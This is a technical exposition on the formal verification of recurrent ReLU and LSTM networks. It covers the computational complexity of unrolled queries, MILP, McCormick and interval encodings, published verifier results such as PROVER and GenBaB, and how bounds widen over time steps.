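The repeated copies of the cell also add binary variables. Eight steps contain 36 copies, with up to 576 binaries, compared with 128 when each state appears once. All copies of the same hidden state agree in a true solution, but copies of the same δ can take different fractional values in the relaxed linear programmes, so the solver may have to branch on several of them.

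### Case combinations

An activation pattern assigns one of two cases, zero or positive, to every ReLU at every time step. With h hidden units and T steps, there are up to 2^(hT) patterns. For the pendulum controller over eight steps, this limit is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. One more step adds 52 variables to the encoding but multiplies the limit by 65,536.

Many patterns may be impossible. At the first step, each of the controller's 16 pre-activations is a linear function of two inputs, so it changes sign along a line in the plane. Sixteen lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions, and the pattern is constant inside each region. So at most 137 of the 65,536 patterns can occur at that step, excluding inputs that lie exactly on a line.

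The query can be easy even when every pattern is possible. Over five steps the accumulator can produce all 32 patterns, because an input of 0.1 makes its neuron positive and an input of −3 makes it zero, in any order. The solver can still prove with a single linear programme that the state at a given step stays below 16. An exhaustive search checks at most 2^(hT) patterns, and a solver that rules out many at once may do far less work.

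### NP-completeness for a fixed number of steps

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

An activation pattern can serve as the certificate for an unrolled ReLU query. Once the pattern fixes the case for every ReLU and one option is chosen for each "or" in the violation condition, a single linear programme determines whether a violation exists under those choices. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) likewise applies the guessing to the ReLU nodes rather than the input values. Without ReLUs there is no activation pattern to guess, and Bollig notes that the query can then be solved in polynomial time.

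To prove that the problem is also as hard as any in NP, Bollig translates logical formulas into networks. The formulas are lists of clauses such as "X_1 or X_2 or not X_3", and the question whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-complete. The network has one input r_i for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause it computes

1 − ReLU(r_3 − r_1 − r_2)

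which is 0 if X_1 and X_2 are false and X_3 is true, and 1 for every other choice. The network adds up these values, so with k clauses the sum is k exactly when the choice satisfies all of them.

The inputs are real numbers, however, and a solver could choose 0.5. For each input the network therefore also computes

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

which is 0 only at r = 0 and r = 1. A query that requires all these extra outputs to be 0 and the sum to be k is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

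Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in an earlier proof that reachability is NP-complete and showed that it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A network with one hidden layer is also a recurrent network that runs for one step from state 0. Recurrent queries are therefore NP-hard even at T = 1 if the numbers of inputs and hidden units can grow.

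These results concern finding a violation. Bollig shows that the complementary problem, proving the property, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short evidence for SAT, but no known method gives short evidence for UNSAT in general. A branch-and-bound proof can consist of exponentially many infeasible subproblems.

### Unary and binary horizons

The complexity of a query with a growing horizon T depends on whether the problem statement gives T in unary or binary. A horizon of one million steps takes a million marks in unary but 20 digits in binary. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem statement, so the same running time can be polynomial when T is in unary and exponential when it is in binary.

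Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU network that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones and then runs repeatedly on its own output, with no further input. The network can have many layers, but no hidden layer has more than four neurons. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given box reaches a given target box within T iterations. They prove that this is NP-complete when T is written in unary, NEXP-complete when T is written in binary, and undecidable when there is no limit on T. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time.

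The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Two of the four numbers store the tape and the machine's internal state, and a third is working space. The proof encodes the tape symbols 0 and 1 as the base-4 digits 1 and 3. The unused digits leave gaps between the codes, which are needed because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from one answer to another at a single point. Each step of the machine takes a fixed number of iterations, so the number of iterations is proportional to the machine's running time.

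Most points in the starting box do not encode a tape, and the network could reach the target from one of them by accident. The fourth number prevents this. It starts at 0, becomes positive if the network reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The target box requires it to be 0.

The same construction works for a recurrent network with inputs if its cell is allowed to have several layers. The cell adds the current input to its old state before applying the four-number network, and P sets every input after the first to 0, so the first input acts as the starting point.

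An unrolled query contains all T copies of the cell, which corresponds to writing T in unary, so deciding it is in NP relative to the query's length, however long the horizon. When T is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, and no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. A method that avoids writing out the copies, for example by summarizing many steps at once, therefore cannot decide every query in time polynomial in the size of the cell and the number of digits in T.

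The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the network's smallest output with an error below 1/4 is NP-hard for unary T, NEXP-hard for binary T and undecidable when T has no limit. Networks of width 1 are easy to verify, and the case of width 2 is open.

Sälzer and Lange show that width and the number of inputs can make a query NP-hard even when the network has only one layer. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of verification scales with depth, or the number of steps, and not with width. This is true in their setting, where the width is fixed at four, but too strong as a general rule.

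### Finite alphabets and finite precision

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, obtain related results for another family of sequence models. A state-space model updates its hidden state by a rule that is linear in the old state,

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t-1} + B(x_t)

and then passes the result through a nonlinear function, which they take to be a feed-forward ReLU network. The inputs are words over a finite alphabet, and the question is whether the model accepts some word. In a time-invariant model the matrix A is the same for every input. In a diagonal model it can depend on the input, but it scales each entry of the state separately.

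| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| Word length at most n, n in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Word length at most n, n in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Any length, constant number of bits per value | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from 6 bits) |
| Any length, exact arithmetic | undecidable | undecidable |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and lies inside NEXP. The exact difficulty for binary length bounds is open, but Bournez and colleagues settled the corresponding question for iterated ReLU networks.

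The NP-hardness proof shows that a linear recurrence is enough to make choosing the sequence difficult. It starts from the NP-complete problem of choosing columns of a matrix that add up to a target vector. Each letter of the alphabet stands for one column. The state adds up the columns for the letters in the word and counts how often each letter occurs. The output network accepts if the total equals the target and no letter occurs more than once.

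*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves a similar result for recurrent networks that assign weights to strings. When the weights form a probability distribution, finding the highest-weighted string of polynomial length is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the highest weight arbitrarily closely.

Finite precision makes the unbounded problem decidable, because a model with finitely many states must eventually repeat one. If the state after letter 10 equals the state after letter 25, removing letters 11 to 25 does not change the outcome. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if a model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits per value accepts any word, it accepts one of length at most 2^(2Ldb).

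Deployed networks have finite precision, so in principle a long enough horizon covers all their behavior, but for one layer with 16 dimensions and 32-bit values, the bound is 2^1024 steps. The algorithm behind the PSPACE result avoids unrolling by generating a word letter by letter and keeping only the current state in memory.

### With and without a horizon

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for a fixed horizon, and their proof covers every linear temporal logic property that refers to a limited number of steps. They rewrite the property as a Boolean combination of statements that a linear inequality holds after i steps. Each of those steps has finitely many constraints, so a MILP solver can check them.

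Bollig's undecidability result for sequences of any length holds even for a one-layer ReLU cell that reads letters from a finite alphabet. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which move between states at random with probabilities that depend on the letter they read. The network's hidden state stores the probability of being in each of the automaton's states. Each of those states can be entered on only one letter. When the network reads a letter, it subtracts 1 from the pre-activation of every state entered on a different letter, and the ReLU sets those entries to 0. The other entries receive the correct new probabilities. No algorithm can decide in general whether some word brings such an automaton to an accepting state with at least a given probability, so none can decide the corresponding question for recurrent networks.

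### Environments with several next states

When an environment can respond to an action in several ways, its possible futures form a tree. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies feed-forward ReLU agents in environments with at most b possible next states after each action. It expresses properties in bounded computation tree logic, which can combine "on every path" with "on some path" over a limited number of steps.

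Verification against this logic is PSPACE-hard and lies in coNEXP, the class of problems whose complements are in NEXP. The upper bound comes from the size of the MILP. If a formula requires a property to hold on some path, the solver chooses one of the b next states at each step, and the encoding for k steps has size proportional to k·b. If the property must hold on every path, the encoding must include every branch, and its size can grow in proportion to k·b^k. In one example, an agent walking on slippery ice may move in any of three directions regardless of the action it chooses, so ten steps give 3^10 = 59,049 branches.

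Safety properties avoid this growth. To refute "every path stays safe for k steps", the solver needs to find only one path that reaches an unsafe state within k steps. Verifying bounded safety is therefore coNP-complete, as it is for a single feed-forward network. PSPACE-hardness comes from properties that alternate between "every" and "some".

Without a step limit, the problem is undecidable even when the environment is deterministic and the agent has no memory. In the proof, the agent always takes the same action, and the environment's state stores the tape of a Turing machine. So a closed loop can behave like a recurrent network even if its controller is feed-forward.

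### Sigmoid and tanh

The decidability results for a fixed horizon depend on the ReLU being piecewise linear. LSTM cells use sigmoid and tanh, which involve exponentials. Bollig considers a logical language for specifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of the ReLU. Deciding its formulas is equivalent to deciding formulas about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether any algorithm can do that is an open question known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

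Allowing a tolerance δ makes the problem manageable in theory. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the bad region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with sigmoid, tanh and many other smooth activations, including networks that run repeatedly for T steps, with T written in unary. The case where T is written in binary is open.

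### Constructed and trained networks

A worst-case result shows that some queries are hard for every algorithm, or for every known algorithm. It does not establish how often such queries arise, or how long a solver needs for a network with 16 hidden units unrolled over eight steps. The hard examples have weights that encode a logical formula or a computer program, whereas training produces weights for a different purpose. Bournez and colleagues say that their analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

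Their construction also relies on exact real numbers. Each shift of the tape multiplies a stored number, and any error in it, by 4. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision, so it can store a tape of only about 26 base-4 digits. Bournez and colleagues believe that the NEXP-hardness and undecidability disappear if the network never increases the distance between two states, but they have not proved it.

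A particular query requires at most 2^k linear programmes for each option in the violation condition, where k is the number of unstable neurons across all time steps. This gives a better limit than using hT. With 20 unstable neurons, the limit is about a million programmes per option, regardless of the horizon. Bournez and colleagues describe k as the quantity that governs complete solvers in practice and leave a finer analysis of how complexity depends on it as an open problem.

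## Unrolling an LSTM cell

An LSTM (long short-term memory) cell unrolls like a ReLU cell, but each copy contains smooth activation functions and products of two variables that a MILP cannot express exactly. Verifiers for LSTMs therefore enclose these operations in linear bounds or search over intervals. Both approaches can be sound, but neither is complete in the way an exact ReLU solver is.

### The equations

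An LSTM cell passes two vectors to the next time step: the hidden state h_t and the cell state c_t, which serves as a longer-term memory. Its equations use the sigmoid σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which lies between 0 and 1, and tanh, which has a similar S shape but lies between −1 and 1.

```
f_t = σ(W_f [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)         forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i)         input gate
g_t = tanh(W_g [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_g)      candidate
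o_t = σ(W_o [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)         output gate
c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)
```

The square brackets join the old hidden state and the new input into one vector, and * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate is the fraction of the old cell state that the cell keeps. The candidate is new content, and the input gate is the fraction of it that the cell adds. The cell then squashes the new cell state with tanh, and the output gate is the fraction of the result that becomes the new hidden state. For example, if a unit's old cell state is 2 and f = 0.9, i = 0.5, g = 0.8 and o = 0.5, the new cell state is 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and the new hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(2.2), or about 0.49.

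Each hidden unit in an LSTM cell needs three sigmoids, two tanh functions and three products per time step, whereas a unit in a ReLU cell needs one ReLU. With 32 hidden units and seven steps, a ReLU network has 224 nonlinear operations and an LSTM has 1,792 (672 sigmoids, 448 tanh functions and 672 products). If the cell state starts at 0, the first copy of the LSTM cell can omit the forget gate and its product, which saves 64 operations.

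### Why an exact MILP is impossible

Fixing the integer variables in a MILP leaves only linear inequalities, whose solutions form a region with flat sides. If those variables have finitely many possible values, the MILP describes finitely many such regions. Together, these regions can reproduce the two straight pieces of a ReLU's graph, but not the curved graph of a sigmoid or tanh. In Lin and Hong's verifier, for example, splitting a neuron's range at zero makes a ReLU exact on both sides but only tightens the bounds on a tanh.

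The surface p = xy is also curved, so the products would remain a problem even if the gates were piecewise linear. A MILP can represent the product of a binary variable and a bounded one exactly, using the same big-M technique as for a ReLU. That encoding does not work for a gate, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

A solver can always fall back on trying every activation pattern for a ReLU query. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) write that they know of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer for networks with smooth activations. They also prove a link between such networks and Tarski's exponential function problem.

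One half of the proof rewrites every sigmoid y = σ(x) as

(e^x + 1) · y = e^x

and treats tanh similarly. The resulting formulas allow products of variables, so they can also express the LSTM's products. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore decide every LSTM query with a fixed horizon.

The other half starts from an algorithm for verifying networks and uses it to decide formulas with exponentials. It builds the logarithm from the inverses of sigmoid and tanh, using the identity

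ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1)   for 0 < x < 1

The last term comes from the logarithmic version of the ReLU, which LSTMs do not contain. Isac and colleagues leave a proof that doesn't use this function to future work, so their theorem does not show that LSTM queries are as hard as Tarski's problem.

*Verisig* (2018) gives a conditional answer for feed-forward sigmoid networks. Reachability is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

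### Piecewise-linear approximation

One way to fit a sigmoid into a MILP is to replace it with a chain of straight segments, s(z), and add a variable for the error. If each segment joins two points of the curve that are a distance w apart, the error is at most 0.0121w² for a sigmoid and 0.0963w² for tanh. These figures come from the standard bound of w²/8 times the largest second derivative, rounded up. With segments of width 1, the constraints for one sigmoid are

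```
y = s(z) + e
-0.0121 ≤ e ≤ 0.0121
```

together with binary variables that select the segment.

This encoding is sound because every real run of the network satisfies it, with e equal to the actual error. Without e, the method would be unsound because the solver could return UNSAT when the real network exceeds a threshold by 0.005 but the approximation stays below it. A SAT answer may depend on values of e that never occur in the real network's runs, so the user has to run the network on the returned input to check whether the violation is real.

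The allowed errors can add up across the copies. An error of 0.0121 in the input gate changes the cell state by up to 0.0121 at each step. If the forget gate stays close to 1, these changes can total about 0.6 after 50 steps.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) instead bounds each activation between two step functions. On each segment, the lower function equals the activation's minimum and the upper one equals its maximum. For a sigmoid with segments of width 1 and integer endpoints, the two functions are up to 0.23 apart. This gap shrinks in proportion to the segment width w, whereas the error of the straight segments shrinks in proportion to w².

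Their method is sound, and a fine enough division proves any property that holds with some margin. A property that holds with no margin may stay undecided however fine the division is. The same reasoning applies to straight segments with an error term. The method covers only activations that act on one number at a time, so an LSTM's products need separate treatment.

Finer segments need more binary variables. The usual encoding uses one per segment, but Li and colleagues number the segments in binary, so 16 segments need four variables. An LSTM unit has five activations, so it would need 20 binary variables per time step, compared with one for a ReLU unit. For 32 units over seven steps, the totals are 4,480 and 224, excluding any variables for the products.

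### Envelopes for products

Suppose x lies between x_L and x_U, and y between y_L and y_U. Then x − x_L and y − y_L are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (x − x_L)(y − y_L) ≥ 0 gives a linear lower bound on xy. The other three pairs of limits give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. These four inequalities are the McCormick envelope of the product p = xy:

```
p ≥ x_L y + y_L x - x_L y_L
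p ≥ x_U y + y_U x - x_U y_U
p ≤ x_L y + y_U x - x_L y_U
p ≤ x_U y + y_L x - x_U y_L
```

For example, let the forget gate lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and the old cell state between −2 and 2. If the gate is 0.5 and the state is 0, the true product is 0. Both lower bounds give −0.6 and both upper bounds give 0.6, so the solver can assign the product any value from −0.6 to 0.6. The error is largest at this point, the middle of both ranges, where it equals the product of their widths divided by 4. The envelope is exact when either variable is at one of its limits.

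The envelope is sound but not complete. Splitting the gate's range at 0.5 halves the worst error to 0.3, and further splits reduce it again, but each split adds subproblems. As with the segments, the solver can prove a property that holds with a margin if it can split all the ranges finely enough.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, use the same four planes in the verifier α,β-CROWN. Bound propagation needs one lower and one upper plane for each product, so they take a weighted average of the two lower planes and another of the two upper planes. Any such average is still sound, so they can adjust the weights to get the tightest bound on the network's output.

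### How the cell state grows

The width of a product's envelope depends on the range of the cell state, which can grow from step to step. The gates are less than 1 and the candidate lies between −1 and 1, so

|c_t| ≤ f_t |c_{t−1}| + i_t |g_t| < |c_{t−1}| + 1

Starting from c_0 = 0, the cell state therefore stays below t in absolute value. It can come close to t if the gates and the candidate are all near 1 at every step, in which case the unit counts time steps.

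If the forget gate never exceeds some f_max below 1, each step multiplies the old bound by f_max before adding 1. This gives a geometric series:

|c_t| ≤ 1 + f_max + f_max² + … + f_max^(t−1) = (1 − f_max^t) / (1 − f_max)

The bound levels off at 1/(1 − f_max), which is 10 for f_max = 0.9 and 100 for f_max = 0.99.

Such an f_max always exists when the inputs are bounded, because the hidden state lies between −1 and 1 and so the forget gate's pre-activation has a maximum B. With f_max = σ(B), the limit is 1 + e^B, which is 8.4 for B = 2 and 149 for B = 5. For B = 5, the bound is only 42.6 after 50 steps, so it grows nearly linearly over those steps.

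The table gives the largest error of the envelope for f_t * c_{t−1}, with the cell state anywhere within its bound.

| Step t | Bound on the old state, gate up to 1 | Envelope error | Bound on the old state, gate up to 0.9 | Envelope error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.44 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.13 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 19 | 9.5 | 8.65 | 3.89 |
| 50 | 49 | 24.5 | 9.94 | 4.47 |

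These errors do not widen the range of the cell state, because the envelope stays within the product's extremes. But they loosen the solver's constraint on how the new cell state depends on the gate and the old state. An error of 4.5 around a true value of 0 allows tanh(c_t) to be almost anything between −1 and 1. The error matters little if the cell state is known to be above 5, because its tanh is then between 0.9999 and 1.

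The table describes queries that leave the inputs almost free. In a robustness query with small perturbations, the gate and cell state both have narrow ranges, so the error is far smaller. For a gate between 0.70 and 0.72 and a cell state between 3.0 and 3.1, the error is 0.0005. Even then, a large cell state magnifies uncertainty about the gate. A gate range of 0.02 changes the product by about 0.06 when the cell state is 3, and by 0.6 when it is 30.

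The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler gated cell, does not have this growth. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh value, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. Its envelopes still have errors, but the range of the state does not make the envelopes wider at every step.

### Bounding a gate and its value together

A verifier can also bound a whole expression such as σ(x)·tanh(y) at once, instead of bounding the sigmoid, the tanh and the product separately. *LinSyn* (2022) describes an LSTM's activations as two kinds of two-dimensional functions, a sigmoid times a tanh and a sigmoid times a plain value. Each hidden unit has two of the first kind and one of the second.

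*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVER, a verifier built on this idea. To find a lower plane for σ(x)·tanh(y), PROVER samples 100 points from the ranges of x and y and solves a small linear programme for the plane that lies below the surface at those points with the smallest total gap. The plane may still rise above the surface between the samples, which would make the result unsound, so PROVER calculates the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. The largest violation occurs at a corner of the input region, on an edge, or at a point where the gap's slopes in x and y are both zero, and the equations for these points can be solved directly.

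The tightest plane for one unit does not always give the best bound on the network's output. PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes, one by sampling the whole rectangle and four by sampling triangles within it. It takes a weighted average of these planes and uses gradient descent to find the weights that give the best output bound. In a small example with one LSTM cell, the property requires the second output to exceed the first. Single planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference, which is too low to prove the property. The weighted planes raise the bound to 0.01, which is enough to prove it.

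Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They cut each image into four or seven pieces and fed the network one piece per time step. For each network they took the first 100 images it classified correctly and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01.

| Steps | Hidden units per layer | Layers | Proved with weighted planes | Proved with single planes | Running time with weighted planes (s) |
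|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 91% | 89% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 93% | 92% | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 95% | 65% | 43.1 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 63% | 56% | 32.1 |

Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of units, with no loss of precision. The share of successful proofs fell from 91% with four steps to 63% with seven, which Ryou and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating over the steps. Each row reports a separately trained network, so part of the difference could come from the networks themselves. However, when Shi and colleagues later attacked the seven-step network, they found counterexamples for only 2 of 100 images, so a lack of robustness probably explains little of the drop.

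A separate test on the seven-step network used only ten images. Perturbations were limited to the first piece of each image, and each tool searched for the largest one it could prove safe. PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with weighted ones. POPQORN, an earlier verifier that runs a gradient-based optimisation for every operation, took 2,160 seconds and proved smaller perturbations safe.

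PROVER also handled larger networks. One had two layers of 32 units and classified spoken digits from recordings that averaged 14.7 time steps. Another had four layers of 256 units and recognised physical activities from motion sensor data.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, point out that PROVER chooses the upper and lower planes independently. Their tool, DeepPrism, chooses both by solving one linear programme. The programme minimises a weighted sum of the planes' tilt and the distance between them at the centre of the rectangle, which determines the enclosed volume. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier verifiers in image, speech and sentiment classification.

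### Branching on curves and products

All these planes are sound, but when they fail to prove a property, the verifier must tighten them or answer "unknown". Shi and colleagues extended branch and bound to such cases with GenBaB, which is part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB picks a variable that feeds a nonlinear operation, splits its range in two and computes new bounds for each half. In an LSTM, one split can tighten the bounds on several operations, because the cell state c_t enters both a tanh and the product at the next time step.

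The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero, but a sigmoid or a product has no such obvious point. GenBaB therefore precomputes good splitting points for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. For an LSTM, this takes 761 seconds and is done once per model.

The experiments used PROVER's seven-step MNIST network and two LSTMs that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset in four steps. The limits on pixel changes were 0.01 and 1/255, and GenBaB had up to 300 seconds per image on one graphics card. For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues first removed the images that basic bound propagation could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The table gives counts out of 100 images.

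| Network | PROVER | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Branching added between two and five proofs per network. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, 86 of the 100 images still had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Branching helped much more on a small vision transformer, which also contains products, raising the number of proofs from 1 to 49 out of a possible 67. The CIFAR-10 images for the LSTMs were deliberately chosen to be hard, so the results understate how often the method succeeds on ordinary images.

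Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, note that fixed linear bounds on S-shaped activations can be loose enough to slow down the whole verification. They derive bounds that a verifier can tune during the search.

Soundness is also easier to lose than with ReLUs. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier tool's reported result of 96 verified images out of 100 on a feed-forward sigmoid network. Their own attack found counterexamples for 8 images on the same network, so some of those proofs must be wrong.

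### Interval constraint solvers

Many SMT solvers have no exponential function, so *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025), which checks graph neural networks with SMT solvers, lists the ReLU as exact and the sigmoid as requiring approximation. Some solvers accept sigmoids, tanh functions and products directly and handle them with intervals. They start with an interval for every variable, use each constraint to narrow the intervals, and split an interval when no constraint narrows it further. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the search contains no solution.

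For example, suppose a query tests whether a hidden unit can reach 0.9 at the first step, with c_0 = 0. The output gate is below 1, so h_1 ≥ 0.9 requires tanh(c_1) > 0.9, and therefore c_1 > 1.47. But c_1 = i_1 * g_1 is less than 1, so the query is UNSAT and the solver needs no splits. At the second step, the cell state can come close to 2, so this bound no longer rules out 0.9 and the solver has to examine the weights and inputs.

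An UNSAT answer is sound if the solver rounds every interval outwards, so that rounding never removes a solution. Completeness holds only up to a tolerance, because the solver can keep splitting until the remaining box is tiny without proving that it contains an exact solution. It can then report only a candidate solution.

*Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle, 2023) verifies safety properties of LSTMs with iSAT, a solver of this type. iSAT handles logical combinations of linear and nonlinear constraints, including functions such as the exponential, so the gates don't need a piecewise-linear replacement. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) had already applied the solver to networks with sigmoid activations.

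### Removing the products

Engineers can also change the cell to make it easier to analyse. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) replaces the multiplicative gates of LSTM and GRU cells with an affine update (a weighted sum plus a constant). The new network matched the accuracy of standard LSTMs and GRUs on one time-series benchmark, although it may need more units for complex tasks. The change was meant to help prove that a control system is stable, rather than to check a fixed number of steps. In an unrolled query, it would remove the products and leave tanh as the only nonlinear operation.

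## Measurements of bounds and unstable neurons over time steps

The number of unstable neurons depends on the computed pre-activation ranges, which usually widen from one copy of the cell to the next. Part of the widening is real, because perturbations at successive steps can add up. The rest comes from loose bounds, and a better bounding method can remove some of it.

### The interval recursion

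Suppose every entry of the input x_t can move by up to ε, and let r_{t-1} be the vector of half-widths of the ranges for the old hidden state. A term with weight w in a neuron's weighted sum can move by at most |w| times the half-width of the value it multiplies. Adding up these movements gives the half-width of the pre-activation. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the same number limits the half-width of the new state:

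r_t = |W_h| r_{t−1} + |W_x| ε

Here |W_h| is the matrix W_h without its minus signs, and ε stands for a vector with the same limit in every entry. The formula gives the exact width of the interval bounds while every neuron stays positive, and an overestimate when a ReLU cuts off part of a range. If the initial state is known, r_0 is 0 and the recursion adds up to

r_t = (I + |W_h| + |W_h|² + … + |W_h|^(t−1)) |W_x| ε

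The growth of this sum depends on the spectral radius of |W_h|, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The half-widths level off at (I − |W_h|)^(−1) |W_x| ε if the spectral radius is below 1, and generally grow geometrically if it is above 1. The spectral radius always lies between the smallest and largest row sums of |W_h|, so these sums provide a quick check.

The table shows the half-width when every row of |W_h| has the same sum and the current input adds 0.1 at each step.

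| Step t | Row sum 0.5 | Row sum 1 | Row sum 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 665 |

The accumulator of Jacoby, Barrett and Katz belongs in the middle column because its recurrent weight is 1. The recursion also holds for tanh, whose slope never exceeds 1, but a tanh state stays between −1 and 1, so its range cannot grow beyond that interval.

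### Lost cancellations

Dropping the minus signs from W_h ignores any cancellation between neurons. Consider a cell with two neurons, a and b, whose inputs are fixed and contribute the constants 1 and −0.2:

```
new a = ReLU(0.6 a - 0.6 b + 1)
new b = ReLU(0.6 a + 0.6 b - 0.2)
```

If both states are 1, they stay at 1. Suppose an earlier perturbation has left each between 0.9 and 1.1. Every update rotates the deviation from 1 by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, so the perturbation dies out. But each row of |W_h| sums to 1.2, so the interval bounds widen by 20% per step.

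| Further steps | Half-width of interval bounds | True half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.019 |
| 13 | 1.07 | 0.017 |

After 13 steps the lower interval bounds fall below zero, so both neurons become unstable, although their true values lie between 0.98 and 1.02. The possible states form a shrinking, rotating square. Interval bounds enclose it in an upright box, and the next step rotates the whole box, including corners that no run of the network can reach. This build-up of error is known as the wrapping effect, the term used in *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024).

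### From wider ranges to weaker constraints

If a pre-activation's range has centre c and half-width r, the neuron is unstable exactly when |c| is less than r. Suppose a cell has 64 units whose centres are spread evenly between −2 and 2 at every step. With the half-widths from the first table, about 58 of the 640 neurons in ten copies are unstable for a row sum of 0.5, 176 for a row sum of 1, and 415 for a row sum of 1.5. Once the half-width levels off, each extra step adds about the same number of unstable neurons, but if it keeps growing, each step adds more than the one before until every unit in a new copy is unstable.

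Wider ranges also weaken the big-M constraints of the neurons that were already unstable. With a fractional δ, the constraints allow the state to rise as far as the straight line

h = u (z − l) / (u − l)

which runs from zero at the lower bound l to u at the upper bound. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle around the ReLU's graph. At z = 0 the true state is 0, but the line allows −lu/(u − l). For a range from −r to r this is r/2, so doubling the range doubles the largest error and quadruples the triangle's area. The next copy of the cell receives this error as part of its incoming state, which can widen its ranges further.

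### The two-input network

The small network of Hosseini and colleagues shows how far the bounds can drift from the truth. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its output z starts at 0. At every step it computes

```
y_1 = ReLU(x_2 - x_1)
y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)
new z = ReLU(y_1 - y_2 + old z)
```

Since x_1 is never negative, y_1 never exceeds y_2, and the output stays at 0. Interval bounds put y_1 between 0 and 1 and y_2 between 0 and 2 but do not capture the fact that y_1 never exceeds y_2, so the upper bound on the output after t steps is t.

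A linear relaxation keeps the inputs in the problem. The neuron y_2 is stable and equals x_1 + x_2. The triangle relaxation of y_1, whose pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, gives y_1 ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2. So y_1 − y_2 is at most 1/2 − 1.5x_1 − 0.5x_2, which is largest when both inputs are 0. There the relaxation allows y_1 = 1/2, although the true value is 0. The same inputs are feasible at every step, so the bound on the output after t steps is t/2.

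This figure holds only if the bounds for the output neuron come from the relaxation itself. If the encoder takes them from interval arithmetic instead, the neuron's pre-activation at the first step appears to lie between −2 and 1, and the upper line of its relaxation allows an output of 0.83 rather than 0.5.

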